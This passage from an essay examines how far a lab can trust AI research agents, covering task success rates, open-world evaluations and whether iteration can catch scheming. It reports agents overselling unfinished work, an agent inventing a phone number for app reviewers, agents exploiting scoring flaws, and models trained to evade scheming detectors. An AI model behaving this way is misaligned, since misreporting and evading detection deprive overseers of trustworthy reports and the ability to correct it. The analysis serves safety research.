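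Laboratories could give agents shorter tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI estimate. Naam made an uncertain upward adjustment to the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. With 16-minute tasks, a thirtyfold speed-up would leave the researcher 32 seconds to review each one.

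Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) also gives figures for broader categories, including 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

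Novelty doesn't explain this order very well. Agents did worst at writing code for running models, which is an established kind of engineering. The spread is still a reason for caution in gradual deployment, because a laboratory that gave its agents more duties after watching them monitor training runs would have learned little about how well they write that code.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret. OpenAI cautioned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. If agents always succeeded at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 20 per cent of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 5 to 43 per cent would double the overall success rate from 23 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agents. The figures could also understate any improvement, since people who come to trust an assistant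 may give it harder work.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. An assistant that fails at half its tasks can still be very useful if people notice when it has failed.

### Work that looks finished

People don't always notice the assistants' mistakes. TechRadar reports that AI agents often need close supervision because work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Greenblatt similarly wrote in 2026 that assistants oversell unfinished work.

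Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 46 and honestly reports nine-tenths of its failures. It presents about five of the 54 failures as successes, so of the 51 tasks it reports as done, about one in ten is not. The researcher can't tell which without checking all 51. The record used to decide whether to give the agent harder work also shows about 51 successes instead of 46.

Some of these problems show up only when someone reads through what an agent did. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for tests that give an agent one long, messy task in the real world and have experts study its logs. They point out that benchmarks can overstate ability, because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Benchmarks can also understate ability when an agent fails because of an obstacle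 unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website's security check. In an open-world evaluation, a person can remove such an obstacle.

For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The project cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for developing the app and nearly all the rest was for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Unprompted, the agent found a cheaper way of working.

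It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run would have passed a benchmark that scored only whether the app appeared in the store. An app like this isn't novel research, but the form was the kind of small, unplanned obstacle that Barnett and Gillen expect to come up often in a large project. The agent was skilled enough to get past the form, but it did so dishonestly.

One run can reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for, but it can't show how common the failure is. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above 5 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such demonstrations show what an agent can do at its best, not how reliable it is. They also warn that a long task's logs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so even a careful analysis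 may miss something. After surveying similar tests, they report that agents often exploit flaws in the scoring when unsupervised.

### The pace of the steps

Gradual deployment takes time, and AI-assisted research shortens the time between models. In response, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

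If one researcher's assistant did 90 tasks a day, it would do 1,260 in 14 days. If people found no serious failure among them, the rule of three would put the failure rate on such tasks below about 0.24 per cent. But none of those tasks would be capabilities research, because the wait excludes that use, so the laboratory would still be putting the assistant to a new kind of use when the wait ended.

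The time needed depends on how hard the remaining problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers and governments can make the risks very small through the right choices, including going more slowly. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasters of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The forecasters doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems.

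### The dispute over iteration

Leike and Garriga-Alonso think that repeated correction can keep up with more capable systems, while Yudkowsky worries about the first failure that nobody can undo. He could agree with them about low-stakes research. The dispute is over how much people can infer from a long record of low-stakes work about a decision such as approving a successor.

One critic of Clymer's plan argued that iteration breaks down for scheming in particular. If a detector catches a model planning to deceive its developers, and they train the model until the detector stops flagging it, they can't tell from that detector whether they removed the scheming or only taught the model to avoid detection. Clymer agreed that this kind of iteration is tricky, but thought researchers could keep a second detector out of training and use it to check what the first round of training had done.

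Another participant proposed keeping the detector out of training. If it found scheming, developers would discard the model and train a new one by a different method. Suppose half of all newly trained models scheme, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those and never flags an honest one. Of every 100 models, 50 honest ones and 10 schemers pass, so a model that passes has a 17 per cent chance of being a schemer, down from 50 per cent before the test. But if 95 per cent of new models scheme, 5 honest ones and 19 schemers pass, and the chance is 79 per cent.

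The same procedure therefore looks reasonable to someone who expects training to produce mostly honest models and nearly useless to someone who expects the opposite. This difference in expectations explains much of the disagreement between Leike and Yudkowsky. Evidence about how often ordinary training produces scheming would reduce the disagreement, but the detector's results alone can't provide it, because nobody knows how many schemers the detector misses.

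A clean record in use has the same weakness. Suppose an assistant has done 3,000 research tasks and nobody has noticed a serious failure. The rule of three puts the rate of noticed failures below 0.1 per cent. If reviewers notice only one serious failure in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent. If the laboratory also replaced the underlying model five times during those tasks, the current model may have done only 500 of them, which raises the upper limit to 6 per cent. These estimates don't account for an assistant that behaves well on small tasks because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving on them.

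High-stakes decisions are also rare, so their record is short. A laboratory that has approved three successor models without a disaster can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 63 per cent per approval. After ten approvals without a disaster, the limit is still 26 per cent. The laboratory will have other evidence about each model, and the true rate may be far lower, but lowering the limit to 1 per cent from the record alone would take about 300 such approvals.
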